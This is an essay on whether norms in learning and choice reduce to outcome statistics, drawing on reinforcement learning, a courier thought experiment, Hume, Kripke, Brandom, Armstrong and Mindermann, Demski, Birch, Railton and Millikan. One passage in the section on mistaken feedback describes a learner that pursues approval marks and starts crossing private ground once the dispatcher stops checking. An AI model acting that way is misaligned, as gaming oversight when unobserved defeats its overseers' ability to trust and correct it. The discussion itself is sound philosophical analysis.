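# Normativity in learning and action selection, and whether it can be reduced to outcome statistics

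## What it means to say that learning involves norms

A norm, here, is a standard that sorts actions or results into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The rule against trespassing is a norm, and so is a teacher's idea of what counts as a correct sum. People, animals and computer programs learn from experience, and a learner can record what followed each action, how often, and how rewarding it was. The frequencies, probabilities and average rewards in such a record are its outcome statistics. On one view, outcome statistics alone can't amount to a norm, because a learner needs some standard of what is acceptable before it can count a result as a mistake or rule an action out. On the opposing view, a norm is only one more thing to keep statistics on, perhaps with a large penalty for violations.

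### How a learner uses outcomes

The most explicit account of learning from outcomes comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard model. A learner, or agent, is in some *state*, which is roughly its situation as far as it can tell. It chooses an *action* using its *policy*, a rule that gives either one action or a probability for each possible action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to that action in that state, and the situation changes. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of these numbers, which is the average over possible results, weighted by their probability. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after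 15 steps counts as 0.86; with a factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The learner seldom knows the probabilities at the start, so it learns from its errors. For each state, it keeps an estimate of the state's *value*, the total reward to expect from there onward. After each step it computes a prediction error, which *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) writes as $r + \gamma v(s') - v(s)$. This is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the old estimate. The error is positive when things went better than estimated and negative when they went worse, and the learner shifts the old estimate by some fraction of it.

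The reward function is the measure of better and worse, and Murphy's survey describes two sources of reward. In the general picture, the agent computes rewards itself by comparing its state with an internal goal. In the Markov decision process, a simplified model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, the environment sends the reward. The difference matters for whether norms can be reduced to outcome statistics, though an engineer can mostly ignore it. A reward that arrives from outside looks like one more observed outcome, while a reward computed by comparison with a goal already has a standard built into it.

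### Two couriers

Suppose a courier earns 10 for a delivery by a shortcut and 4 for the same delivery by the road. On 30% of shortcut trips, the path is blocked and the courier must cross private ground. Nobody charges the courier for crossing and the pay stays the same, so the shortcut is much better on pay alone.

Suppose two couriers have identical records of past trips. The cost-counting courier treats a crossing as a cost of 25. The shortcut is then worth 10 − 0.3 × 25 = 2.5, which is less than 4, so this courier takes the road. The rule-keeping courier rules out any route that risks a crossing, without calculating its value, and takes the road because it is the only route left. At these rates of pay, someone who watched both couriers for a year could not tell them apart.

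Then the shortcut starts to pay 12. The cost-counting courier now values it at 4.5 and takes it (the switch comes at 11.5). The rule-keeping courier stays on the road. Changes in the frequency of crossings separate them as well:

| Shortcut pays | Trips with a crossing | Value to the cost-counting courier | Cost-counting courier takes | Rule-keeping courier takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 2.5 | road | road |
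| 12 | 30% | 4.5 | shortcut | road |
| 10 | 20% | 5 | shortcut | road |
| 10 | 0% | 10 | shortcut | shortcut |

The bottom row shows that outcome statistics also matter to the rule-keeping courier, who has to know whether the shortcut ever crosses private ground. But this courier treats the frequency as evidence about whether the rule applies, while the cost-counting courier uses it as a weight in a sum.

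Suppose the courier that subtracts 25 for each crossing has reached an estimate of 2.5. A trip without a crossing yields 10, a prediction error of +7.5. A trip with a crossing yields 10 − 25 = −15, an error of −17.5. Crossings happen on 30% of trips, so the errors cancel on average (0.7 × 7.5 = 0.3 × 17.5 = 5.25) and the estimate stays around 2.5. Without the subtraction, the estimate settles at 10, and a crossing produces no error because that trip also yields 10. The ground and the frequency of crossings are the same in both calculations.

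### Grading and forbidding

Philosophers have a vocabulary for the difference between the couriers. *Evaluative* terms, such as good, bad, better and best, grade things. *Deontic* terms say what is permitted, required or forbidden. Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, lists five differences between the two families:

- Deontic terms define one another: an act is required when omitting it is not permitted. Good and bad have no such partner.
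- Good and bad come in degrees. No act is "more required" than another.
- Between good and bad lies a neutral zone. Between required and forbidden there is none. If either of two antidotes would save a patient, giving antidote A is optional, which is a different thing from being halfway to forbidden.
- Bad is the reverse of good, as minus is of plus, while forbidden is only the absence of permitted. Berker (2024), in *Is There Anti-Fittingness?*, puts this as the claim that badness is anti-goodness, not non-goodness.
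- Whether an act is required or permitted depends on what else the agent could do, in a way that its goodness does not.

(Knoks and Slavkovik, discussed next, credit Berker with this list, but their table reverses the last item.) The dependence on alternatives means that the rule-keeping courier need not keep the rule in every case. The shortcut might well be permissible if the road were flooded and the parcel held insulin, but it is not permissible for an extra 2 in pay.

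Rewards belong with the grading terms. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that a reward signal cannot itself be a deontic verdict because it is a matter of degree. Deontic words apply to a reinforcement learner only indirectly: an action is "right" for the agent insofar as it belongs to the policy that collects the most reward. On that reading, the shortcut becomes right for the cost-counting courier as soon as the pay passes 11.5. This sense of "right" is usable, but the rewards determine the verdict.

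Tappolet argues in *The normativity of evaluative concepts* that the distinction is real, though some philosophers have denied that it goes deep. She recalls that Rudolf Carnap took "Killing is bad" to be the command "Don't kill" in a misleading grammatical form, and that Richard Hare thought sentences with "good" and "right" could be replaced by sentences with "ought". She points out that anyone who has learned the words knows that what is good is not bad, whereas G. E. Moore's claim that one must do whatever has the best consequences is not a truism, though it may be true. This seems right, but it shows only that the two families of concepts differ. Facts about what is best might still settle what is required.

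### What people do and what they approve of

"Norm" is also ambiguous in a way that matters more for the statistics. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes *descriptive* norms, what most people do, from *injunctive* norms, what people approve of or think one ought to do. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of.

Litter pulls them apart. The researchers put a handbill under the windshield wipers of 139 visitors to a hospital garage that had no bins, having first either cleaned the floor or strewn it with rubbish. On the littered floor 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, on the clean floor 11%. Where a stranger had just dropped a handbill in front of them, which drew their eyes to the floor, the figures were 54% and 6%. The general disapproval of littering was the same throughout, and only the evidence of what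 other people did had changed. (The finer details are less secure. FORRT's *Social Norms*, an open textbook chapter, reports a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues in which the state of the setting again mattered, but even a single piece of litter could lead people to litter. Cialdini and colleagues had expected a lone piece to discourage it, and their own drop from 18% to 10% in a second study was not statistically significant.)

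A descriptive norm is already a statistic about what people do, so reducing it to one requires no argument. The dispute is about norms of acceptability, which are injunctive. How often others do something clearly influences people's behavior, but the garage experiment does not show that drivers who saw a littered floor thought littering was acceptable.

Even injunctive norms give the reductive view some support. Cialdini and colleagues describe these norms as working through the promise of social sanctions, and a sanction (any reaction by others, from a frown to imprisonment, that encourages or discourages an act) has a frequency and a severity, like other outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* distinguishes people who obey a norm merely to avoid punishment from people who obey it because it seems right. The first group resembles the courier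 who treats 25 as the expected penalty for getting caught. The entry also raises the question of how people learn norms. Seeing that most people act alike may sometimes be enough, and sometimes it may take a sanction. Either way, people may get a norm from statistics, but it doesn't follow that the norm is about statistics. For example, a child who learns from frowns not to interrupt can still think interrupting is rude when nobody frowns.

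### The argument, step by step

The following case for a standard over and above the outcome statistics is a reconstruction from claims that philosophers and scientists have defended separately, since no single author states all of it.

1. Learning what to do from results requires sorting them into successes and failures.
2. Choosing what to do requires sorting the available actions into open and closed.
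3. The frequencies of what follows from each action fix neither sorting.
4. So a learner that learns and chooses needs a standard besides the frequencies.

The claim about success and failure is easiest to see in a *bandit* problem, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payout rates. In Murphy's simplest version, every result is a success or a failure, and the learner's belief about an option depends only on prior assumptions and the number of successes and failures. Suppose the courier starts with no opinion (formally, a uniform prior) and completes ten deliveries by the shortcut, three of them with a crossing. The same ten trips correctly give an estimated success rate of 8/12, or about 0.67, if a crossing counts as a failure, and 11/12, or about 0.92, if every completed delivery counts as a success.

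This part of the argument seems sound, with two qualifications. First, a learner that only forecasts how often the path will be blocked needs some notion of an accurate forecast, but not of a successful trip. Second, most reinforcement learners grade results on a scale and never classify them as successes or failures. A defender can accept grading instead, but that makes the claim uncontroversial, because a reward function already supplies the grades and nobody in reinforcement learning denies that a learner needs one.

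The claim about open and closed actions is the more ambitious and more doubtful of the two. The cost-counting courier can choose without closing any options, by taking whichever route has the higher value. Picking the best route "closes" the others only in the derivative sense that Knoks and Slavkovik describe, and which routes are closed in that sense changes with the pay. The anti-reductive side needs to show that some choosers set options aside before any comparison, and that doing so is more than assigning those options a very low value.

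Step 3 also has a weakness, because it mentions only frequencies, and outcome statistics include average payoffs too. The statistics determine how the cost-counting courier ranks the routes if the 25 is a payoff, but not if it is a judgement that the courier applies to the record. The pay slip shows 10 whether or not there was a crossing, which supports treating the 25 as a judgement. Someone who thinks of the 25 as discomfort that the courier feels on each crossing and remembers will instead treat it as a payoff.

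### The re-encoding objection and three tests

The main objection to the argument is that a learner of outcomes can incorporate any standard. A designer can treat a violation of the standard as one more feature of outcomes and assign it a number. Suppose the rule-keeping courier refuses every route that risks a crossing. If "took a route that risks a crossing" has a reward of −1,000, an ordinary learner that maximizes average reward will refuse such routes too, whether the shortcut is worth 12 or 500. A separate norm then seems unnecessary. Knoks and Slavkovik find this reasoning behind much recent research on moral machines, which treats moral good and evil as further goals that a designer writes into a reward function and a machine learns through standard training. They call the reasoning sensible, though very general. Moral philosophers call a closely related move *consequentializing*,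 which means rewriting a theory with rules as a ranking of outcomes, and mathematicians have proved theorems about what reward functions can and cannot express.

Whether a re-encoding succeeds depends on the test applied. The least demanding test is whether it gives the same verdicts in the given cases. A penalty of 25 passes this test as long as the shortcut's reward is 10 and 30% of trips involve a crossing. Such agreement proves little by itself. Berker says that "biconditionals are cheap" about the formula that an act is required if and only if it leads to the best outcomes. Even if the formula is true, it would not make being required a way of being best.

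A harder test is whether behaviour stays the same when payoffs or probabilities change. With a penalty of 25, the courier takes the shortcut as soon as it pays 12. A penalty of 100 prevents this until the pay passes 34, but if crossings fall to 5% of trips, a shortcut that pays 10 has an expected value of 5 and the courier takes it. The −1,000 works better because it applies to choosing the risky route, however rare crossings are, unless they never happen. Even so, the courier would take the route for a payment of 1,005. A number attached to choosing the route also may not describe an outcome of that choice.

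The last test is whether the re-encoding gives the same explanation of why the act is wrong. For Knoks and Slavkovik, a normative explanation answers this kind of question, and "it maximized the reward" is uninformative as a justification. The rule-keeping courier can say that the shortcut is wrong because the ground belongs to someone else. The figure of −1,000 doesn't include that reason, and the designer presumably chose that number because the route was already off limits.

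A reductionist can still pass this test. Berker takes the serious consequentialist to hold that an act is required if and only if, *and because*, it leads to the best outcomes. On that view, crossing is wrong because of what it does to the owner, the 25 measures that harm, and the rule roughly summarizes many such sums. Berker adds that requirement would then depend on value without being a kind of value, so the two would still not be identical. A crossing that harms nobody and that nobody ever discovers would test this view. If that crossing is still wrong, harm to the owner was not the whole reason.

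## Arguments that frequencies alone do not define a mistake

The case for a separate standard depends most on its third step, which holds that how often each result follows each action does not determine which results are failures or which actions are closed. Philosophers argued for versions of this step long before anyone built a reinforcement learner, and computer scientists have since proved a theorem that closely resembles one of those versions.

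### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morals shift without notice from stating what is the case to stating what ought to be, and he thought they owed the reader an explanation of that step. The courier's record consists of "is" statements: 30% of shortcut trips cross private ground, the pay is the same either way, and nobody charges for crossing. These statements do not logically entail "The courier ought not to cross". The conclusion follows if someone adds "nobody ought to cross private ground without permission", but that premise already contains an "ought".

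Adding more description doesn't help define a mistake, even if it describes people's moral opinions. Suppose the record includes the line "the owner says couriers ought not to cross". That line describes the owner's speech, and it stays true if the owner is mistaken about who owns the ground. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished *mentioning* the word "ought" from *using* it, in a passage Jim O'Shea discusses in *Proceedings of the Graduate Philosophy Conference on Normativity* (Achourioti, Andrade and Staudacher, 2009). A pure description of human behaviour, in Sellars's sense, may mention "ought" but never uses it. This is hard to deny, partly because it follows from what Sellars means by a pure description.

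The best reply to Hume is that two sentences can describe the same fact even when logic alone cannot take us from one to the other. Nobody can deduce "the glass contains H₂O" from "the glass contains water" by logic alone, but chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Wrongness might likewise turn out to be some complicated property of outcomes, such as causing more suffering than the alternatives, even though nobody could learn this from the meaning of the word. Hume's point therefore rules out only inferring a verdict from frequencies without a further premise. A theorist can still state a premise that connects them and argue for it. Statistics can also be evidence for a verdict once a norm is in place, as they are for the rule-keeping courier. And a scientist can still explain, without using "ought", why people say "ought" when they do. O'Shea reads Sellars as holding that norms are conceptually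 irreducible, but that a purely descriptive science could in principle explain the people who live by them.

It is also just as hard to deduce what is "better" from frequencies as to deduce what "ought" to be done, so Hume's argument gives no special support to the view that a learner needs norms on top of rewards. Of the three tests, the argument bears only on whether a re-encoding gives the same explanation of why an act is wrong. A designer can pass the other two, by matching a rule's verdicts and the behaviour of someone who keeps the rule at every rate of pay, without deducing an "ought".

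### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) begins with a sum. Someone has added many times, but never with a number as large as 57. (Kripke picks 57 for convenience. Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so some such number exists for everyone.) Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, *quus*:

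$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All her past answers fit quus exactly as well as they fit plus. If she meant quus, 5 accords with her past meaning and 125 is a mistake. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 correct and 5 the mistake.

Her past answers can't settle which function she meant, since the two functions agree on them. The instructions she gave herself can't settle it either. If she learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result, the sceptic can reply that by "count" she meant *quount*, which is the same as counting unless one of the two heaps had 57 or more marbles in it, in which case the result is 5. The sceptic can reinterpret any rule for interpreting the rule in the same way.

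Kripke raises several objections to the view that a person's dispositions settle what she means by "plus". On that view, she meant addition if she was disposed all along to answer 125 for 68 plus 57, just as an engineer would find out whether a program trained only on sums with numbers below 57 adds or "quadds" by running it on 68 and 57. One objection is that dispositions run out, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before dying. Another is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she regularly forgets to carry, so she adds 8 and 7, writes down the 5, adds 6 and 5, and says 115. If "plus" means whatever function her answers trace out, then 115 is correct for her, and she is computing some strange function of her own without error. Finally, even when she is disposed to say 125, an onlooker can use that fact to predict her answer but not to determine what she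 should say.

The standard reply is that the correct answer is the one a person would give under ideal conditions, with enough time, memory and attention. If ideal conditions are those in which she answers as she should, the definition relies on the norm it was meant to explain. Someone could instead list the conditions in physical terms, such as being rested, sober and unhurried, with a brain large enough for very long numbers. That list contains no norms, but a rested and sober person may still fail to carry the one when adding, and nobody knows what a person with such a large brain would say.

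A better version appeals to self-correction. She says 115, counts it out in coins, compares notes with other people, switches to 125 and stays there. One can describe where her answers settle without using "ought" at all, and for addition this probably works about as well as any reply could. It leaves a residue, though. Someone still has to classify the move from 115 to 125 as a correction and not just a change of mind, and people do sometimes check their work and talk themselves out of a right answer. (Kripke's own solution relies on agreement within a community, which is already a theory of where norms come from.)

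The sceptical argument supports a narrower but more secure conclusion about outcome statistics, which is that matching a norm's verdicts in the recorded cases doesn't guarantee the same behaviour when circumstances change. Two learners can agree on every recorded case and still differ on a new one, such as a sum involving 57 in Kripke's example. Their dispositions would distinguish them, but a disposition is a fact about the learner that goes beyond the record of what has happened. The objection that a disposition justifies nothing falls under the test of explanation, and idealizing the conditions doesn't obviously answer it.

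### Too many patterns

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) raises a similar worry about *regularism*, the theory that a norm is simply a regularity in what people do and a mistake is a break from it. The blog essay *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) calls this worry the gerrymandering objection and traces its classic statement to Kripke.

Suppose a courier makes 200 trips over a winter, all on weekdays, and never crosses private ground. Then one Saturday the courier crosses. This breaks the pattern "never crosses" but not the pattern "never crosses on a weekday", and the whole record now fits "crosses only on Saturdays". Because any record of conduct fits some pattern without exception, "deviates from the pattern" has no definite meaning until someone has chosen the pattern, and that choice isn't in the record. Knowing what the courier *would* do in other circumstances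 extends the pattern but, as the essay points out, still doesn't specify when the courier would be violating anything.

Brandom suggests that a practice contains an implicit norm when people react to deviations with sanctions. The owner's shouting at the courier on Saturday narrows down the possible norms, but the record of shouts still fits several patterns, including "shouts at people who cross", "shouts at people who cross on Saturdays" and "shouts at people in red jackets". The owner may also shout at someone who had permission, and counting that shout as a mistake requires a norm for shouting. Critics have therefore accused Brandom of either reducing norms to behaviour or arguing in a circle. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, defends a reading that escapes both charges but requires correcting Brandom's own account of the project.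 According to Heath's *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, Brandom wants the concept of a social norm to serve as a primitive, and nobody should expect to define a primitive concept in terms of frequencies.

Defining the norm as the simplest pattern that fits the conduct rules out silly patterns, but it doesn't identify regular mistakes. A reductionist will defend the definition by saying that the problem isn't special to norms, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points and scientists cope by preferring the simple ones. "Never crosses" is simpler than "never crosses on a weekday", so it would be the norm. But if the courier absent-mindedly crosses every third Friday, the simplest accurate summary of the courier's conduct includes the Fridays. To treat them as lapses, one has to separate what the courier is trying to do from how well the courier does it, and that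 separation has problems of its own.

### One courier, three goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalize this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers from a person's actions the reward function that the person is pursuing. Most methods assume that people act optimally apart from random noise, but people also make systematic errors. The program therefore has to infer both the reward function $R$ and what the paper calls the *planner* $p$, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner represents all the person's intelligence, laziness and bias. The program observes only the policy $\pi$, and a pair of planner and reward function is compatible with the evidence if $p(R) = \pi$.

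Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and *any* reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, which is to choose the planner that outputs $\pi$ no matter what reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no goal. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person does in every possible state, so neither watching longer nor appealing to the person's dispositions would add any information.

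The cost-counting courier, who takes the road when the shortcut pays 10 and 30% of shortcut trips involve a crossing, fits at least these three descriptions:

| The courier's goal | How the courier chooses | Route taken | Is taking the road a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, minus 25 for each crossing | Picks the best route for that goal | Road | No: 4 is better than 2.5 |
| Pay alone | Wrongly takes off 25 for each crossing, out of an old dread | Road | Yes: it loses 6 per trip |
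| The exact reverse of "pay, minus 25 for each crossing" | Picks the *worst* route for that goal | Road | Yes: it loses 1.5 per trip |

The descriptions match at every rate of pay and every frequency of crossings, since all three couriers switch to the shortcut when it pays more than 11.5. They differ only in which choices are mistakes. This difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because a friend should leave the courier with scruples alone but talk the other courier out of the dread. More generally, a helper's potential shortfall can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, for any policy a helper adopts, there is a possible reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest shortfall that any policy could have.

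The problem also arises with less absurd descriptions than the third. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses button 0 until an outsider presses a button marked X, then presses button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and so on. Perhaps the agent wants to press button 0, and X is a kind of coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press button 1, and X releases it from tiresome social obligations. Or perhaps X changes which button gives it pleasure, and it is fully rational throughout. We know the agent's complete program, and all three interpretations are consistent with it.

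Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists normally would, does not reliably exclude useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, and show that some useless descriptions of a person are about as simple as possible. One gives the person no goal and pairs this with a planner that outputs the observed policy regardless. Another assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. Any planner $p$ and reward $R$ that fit the behavior yield the policy in one short step (applying $p$ to $R$), and another short step turns the policy into either of these descriptions. So neither can be much longer than the shortest description available. Reversing the goal also adds little complexity, since it takes only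 two minus signs.

This part of the argument is solid, provided the programming language is reasonable. They also conjecture that the description people would find sensible is more complex than the useless ones, but this claim is weaker. They argue that a sensible description has to contain the exact strength of every bias (why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, for example), that cultures disagree about what is rational, and that thousands of years of searching have not produced a simple formula. But human behaviour is extremely complex, and the sensible description could still be the shortest way to generate it. The same reasoning would also seem to count against any real theory in physics, where "the law is that everything happens exactly as it does" is a useless rival.

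The analogy with physics helps the critic less than it might seem. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* observes that two physical theories that will always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. Armstrong's *Preferences as an instinctive stance* explains that, on this approach, we ascribe preferences to people in order to satisfy them, not to predict their behaviour. Two descriptions of a person's goals can therefore differ in practice even when they predict the same route, because they can call for opposite kinds of help.

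People nevertheless judge one another's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* that don't come from observation. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong tries to state some of these, and treats rationality as mostly a theory about which factors shouldn't affect a decision. For example, people offer less for a product after hearing a low random number, and practically everyone calls this a bias. Customers might also offer less if the seller insults them than if the seller compliments them. Armstrong would call the reaction to an insult perfectly rational if the exchange will be broadcast to the world, and something between rational and biased if it is private, even though the offers may change by the same amount in all three cases.

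Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as an instance of Hume's gap, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought", but the comparison is loose. What a person wants is presumably a psychological fact, and the missing assumption might be a descriptive one about how human minds work, which evolution has built into everyone. The theorem also concerns an outside observer who must infer an agent's rewards, which a learner that receives its own rewards doesn't have to do. The result therefore supports the anti-reductive claim that frequencies of conduct don't define a mistake, but not the stronger claim that frequencies and payoffs together don't.

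It bears on re-encoding only as a matter of explanation, because compatible descriptions give the same verdicts in the given cases and the same behaviour under every change. The purest form of the re-encoding objection is the description that awards 1 for whatever the person does. The same method can also turn the rule-keeping courier into a reward maximizer whose goal is to do exactly what the rule-keeping courier does, but this doesn't explain why crossing is wrong.

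### When the feedback is wrong

A learner that can't extract a standard from behaviour may still have a teacher who marks each attempt right or wrong. The marks are also outcomes, so the learner can keep statistics on them. The alignment researcher Abram Demski points out in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that teachers make mistakes, some of them systematic, so a learner of norms must be able to reinterpret the feedback it learns from. It can't do this if the marks define what is right, because then no mark can be wrong.

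Demski's main example is language. Jérémy, who reviewed Demski's research agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, summarizes it: nobody knows all the rules of English, and the rules people can state don't quite fit the way people talk, but children still learn the language. They do so without a *gold standard*, a reference reliable enough to check every sentence against.

A statistician can reply that mistaken feedback is one more probability to model, like the error rate of any unreliable instrument. Suppose a dispatcher approves 90% of trips by the road and 20% of trips by the shortcut. A learner can assume that road trips are acceptable and shortcut trips aren't, and that the dispatcher approves 90% of acceptable trips and 20% of unacceptable ones. An approved shortcut is then probably an oversight, and the learner can discount it.

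But the same marks fit another explanation equally well. Perhaps the *shortcut* trips are the acceptable ones, and the dispatcher approves 20% of acceptable trips and 90% of unacceptable ones. The marks are equally likely under both explanations, however many there are. The dispatcher would then be a perverse teacher, analogous to the courier with the reversed goal. Assuming that teachers are usually right favours the first explanation, and that is a sensible assumption, but it can't be derived from the marks. A supervisor who checks the dispatcher's marks only adds another set of marks. Armstrong makes the same point about lies in *Normative assumptions*: when people label other people's statements as lies, the labels are themselves human statements.

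Demski accepts the regress and proposes to build a learner that can take correction at every level. It would learn which trips are acceptable, how to read the dispatcher, how to judge readings of the dispatcher, and so on. It would share lessons between levels because people can give explicit feedback on only a few of them. The motive is partly practical, since a designer who chooses a number for training to optimize usually means something like "good things are roughly in this direction", but the machine is given "good things are precisely this". Demski also wants people to be able to criticize the learner's *reasoning* without first translating the criticism into consequences. For example, a courier who stayed on the road because a coin came up heads decided badly, even if every outcome was good.

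Jérémy's review raises two objections. The first is that language has no single correct usage, since newspapers differ in how they treat facts and genres of fiction differ in what readers will accept. This seems less damaging than it sounds, because local standards are still standards. The second, more serious objection is that if one learner handles all the levels at once, it is unclear what could give feedback on the lessons it applies everywhere, such as a preference for simple explanations. A learner that judges itself will depend heavily on its starting assumptions, and two such learners may reach different conclusions. The review treats this as an open problem rather than a refutation, which is fair for a research agenda. Demski has pursued the theme in later posts of the sequence *Pointing at Normativity*.

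Unlike the couriers with three goals, a learner that treats marks as the target and one that treats them as evidence will eventually behave differently. If the dispatcher stops checking after dark and approves everything, the courier who wants approval will start crossing at night, while the courier who wants to act acceptably, and took approval only as evidence of that, will stay on the road. This argument therefore bears on whether a re-encoding preserves behaviour when payoffs or probabilities change, and Demski's demand for criticism of reasoning also bears on explanation. A reductionist can still match the second courier by adding a hidden variable, "acceptable", to the statistical model and attaching the reward to it. The model may then pass the test of behaviour, but the hidden variable isn't a recorded outcome and looks very much like the norm itself.

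### Whether a skill contains a standard

The discussion so far concerns where a standard could come from. A separate question is whether learning needs a standard of *acceptability* at all, or only a way to grade results as better and worse. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Peter Railton have argued about this in connection with practical skills.

Birch (2021), in *The Skilful Origins of Human Normative Cognition*, starts with the making of stone hand axes. An expert toolmaker has a *cognitive control model*, a representation of how the force and location of a strike affect the way the flint breaks and the sound it makes. When a strike sounds different from the prediction, it feels wrong to the toolmaker, who is dissatisfied with that specific part of the technique. With training, even a tiny mismatch triggers the feeling. Birch concludes that the expert has internalized a norm of correct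 performance. Birch also conjectures that humans first evolved the capacity for norms in order to learn and teach such skills, and later used it for ritual, fairness and kinship. One of the conjecture's nine predictions is that people who feel strongly about their own failures of skill will also feel strongly about their own breaches of social norms. Birch says it had not yet received serious empirical attention.

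Railton (2021), in *Normative Guidance, Evaluative Guidance, and Skill*, objects that a model of causes only describes. A false prediction is a fault in the model, but when an action falls short of a standard, the fault is in the action. Railton imagines a champion mountain biker, stung by the criticism that she is too careful to be exciting, who decides to ride one course as wildly as she can without getting hurt. She skids into a bend, regains control at the last instant and is delighted. A smooth turn would have annoyed her. On an ordinary day her reactions would be reversed because her goal would be different, even though her knowledge of what the pedals, brakes and body weight do to the bike would be the same.

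Railton agrees that statistics are not enough, since an accurate forecast of every skid doesn't make any skid an error. But he adds a target, a cost function or a reward function to the forecasts, and these grade actions rather than dividing them into correct and incorrect. The reasons for grading are practical. A learner copying a master's hand axe starts far from the standard, so if every strike were judged "incorrect", she couldn't tell whether she was getting closer. No two stones are alike, so even her best copy will be inexact, and she has to weigh closeness to the sample against time and wasted flint. Sometimes a strike goes better than she predicted, and then she should repeat it, not correct it. Skill also often has no single right way to conform to, since two riders can get down a mountain equally fast with quite different adjustments of brakes and weight. On this account, norms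 come in later, when somebody adopts one as an ideal to approach.

In a reinforcement learner, the reward likewise determines which direction of prediction error is good and which is bad. A program that only forecasts sounds registers an odd strike as improbable, but that improbability is neither good nor bad.

In *Refining the Skill Hypothesis*, Birch (2021) replies to Railton by proposing a way to test whether the norm belongs to the control model or, as Railton thinks, to the goal. Suppose a skilled rider deliberately rides clumsily so as not to embarrass a weaker companion. If the norm is part of the control model, her clumsy movements should still feel wrong to her, even though they serve her purpose. If they don't, the norm belongs to the goal. Birch suggests that interviews and questionnaires could settle this, and grants that Railton's picture "could well be right", but still treats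 the original version as a real possibility. Birch adds that an agent with a norm of performance must also distinguish its own errors from changes in its surroundings. A bee that misses its target may have failed to correct for the wind, or the wind may have changed, and Birch knows of no evidence that bees register the difference. A count of missed targets would not separate the two causes, but a good causal model might, so passing this test wouldn't show that the agent had a norm.

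Railton seems to have the stronger argument about learning. If so, the claim that learning requires sorting results into successes and failures is too strong, and a designer who re-encodes a technical norm as a reward may well preserve both the judgements and the behaviour that the norm produces. Choosing is different. A rider can trade some smoothness for speed, but the rule-keeping courier doesn't trade somebody's property rights for an extra 2 in pay. Railton explains how people get closer to an ideal, but not whether they must be willing to abandon it for a large enough gain.

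The clumsy ride would also be harder to interpret than Birch allows. A rider who feels uncomfortable may be reacting only to how unusual the movements are for her, which is a matter of frequency. A better subject would be someone who has ridden clumsily for a friend's sake every weekend for years and is no longer surprised by anything about it. If riding this way still feels wrong to her, the feeling is not due to rarity.

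## What norms might be: functions, social practices, attitudes or irreducible facts

If frequencies do not define a mistake, there is little agreement about what does. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing what it takes for a community to *have* a norm with what would *justify* that norm. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews study patterns of conformity that social pressure helps to maintain, with examples ranging from children's games to child marriage. A researcher can report that a village has a norm of child marriage without recommending it. Likewise, a town may be wrong to disapprove of couriers who cross private ground, even though it has a norm against doing so.

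### What a thing is for

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) uses history to explain why a heart that can't pump is defective but a stone that can't pump isn't. Very roughly, a thing has the *proper function* of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists today partly because they did. Animals whose hearts pumped blood left descendants, which is why there are hearts. A diseased heart comes from the same line of copies, so pumping is its function even if it has never pumped properly. On this account, something goes wrong when a thing fails to perform its proper function.

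The definition does not depend on what usually happens. Millikan points out that the typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate. This still counts as failure, because the occasional successes kept the display in existence.

Present dispositions don't settle what something's functions are either. A mouse called Amos is disposed to run from cats, but not under water or just after eating cyanide, so anyone who defines his functions by what he would do in "normal conditions" has to say which conditions are normal. If they are the average conditions for mice, then sending all the other mice into outer space would change Amos's functions. If they are the best conditions for a mouse, they include having no cats around. Millikan instead uses the conditions in which the dispositions of earlier mice actually helped them survive. This improves on the "ideal conditions" that gave trouble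 in the discussion of Kripke's sceptic, because we can identify Millikan's conditions without appealing to a norm.

The drawback of this view is that a thing's function depends entirely on its history. *Functions and Populations* compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, both of which also depend on where a thing came from. Millikan imagines an exact double of a living person that forms by accident from drifting molecules. The double's "heart" would circulate blood, but circulating blood would not be its function, and nothing the double did could count as a failure.

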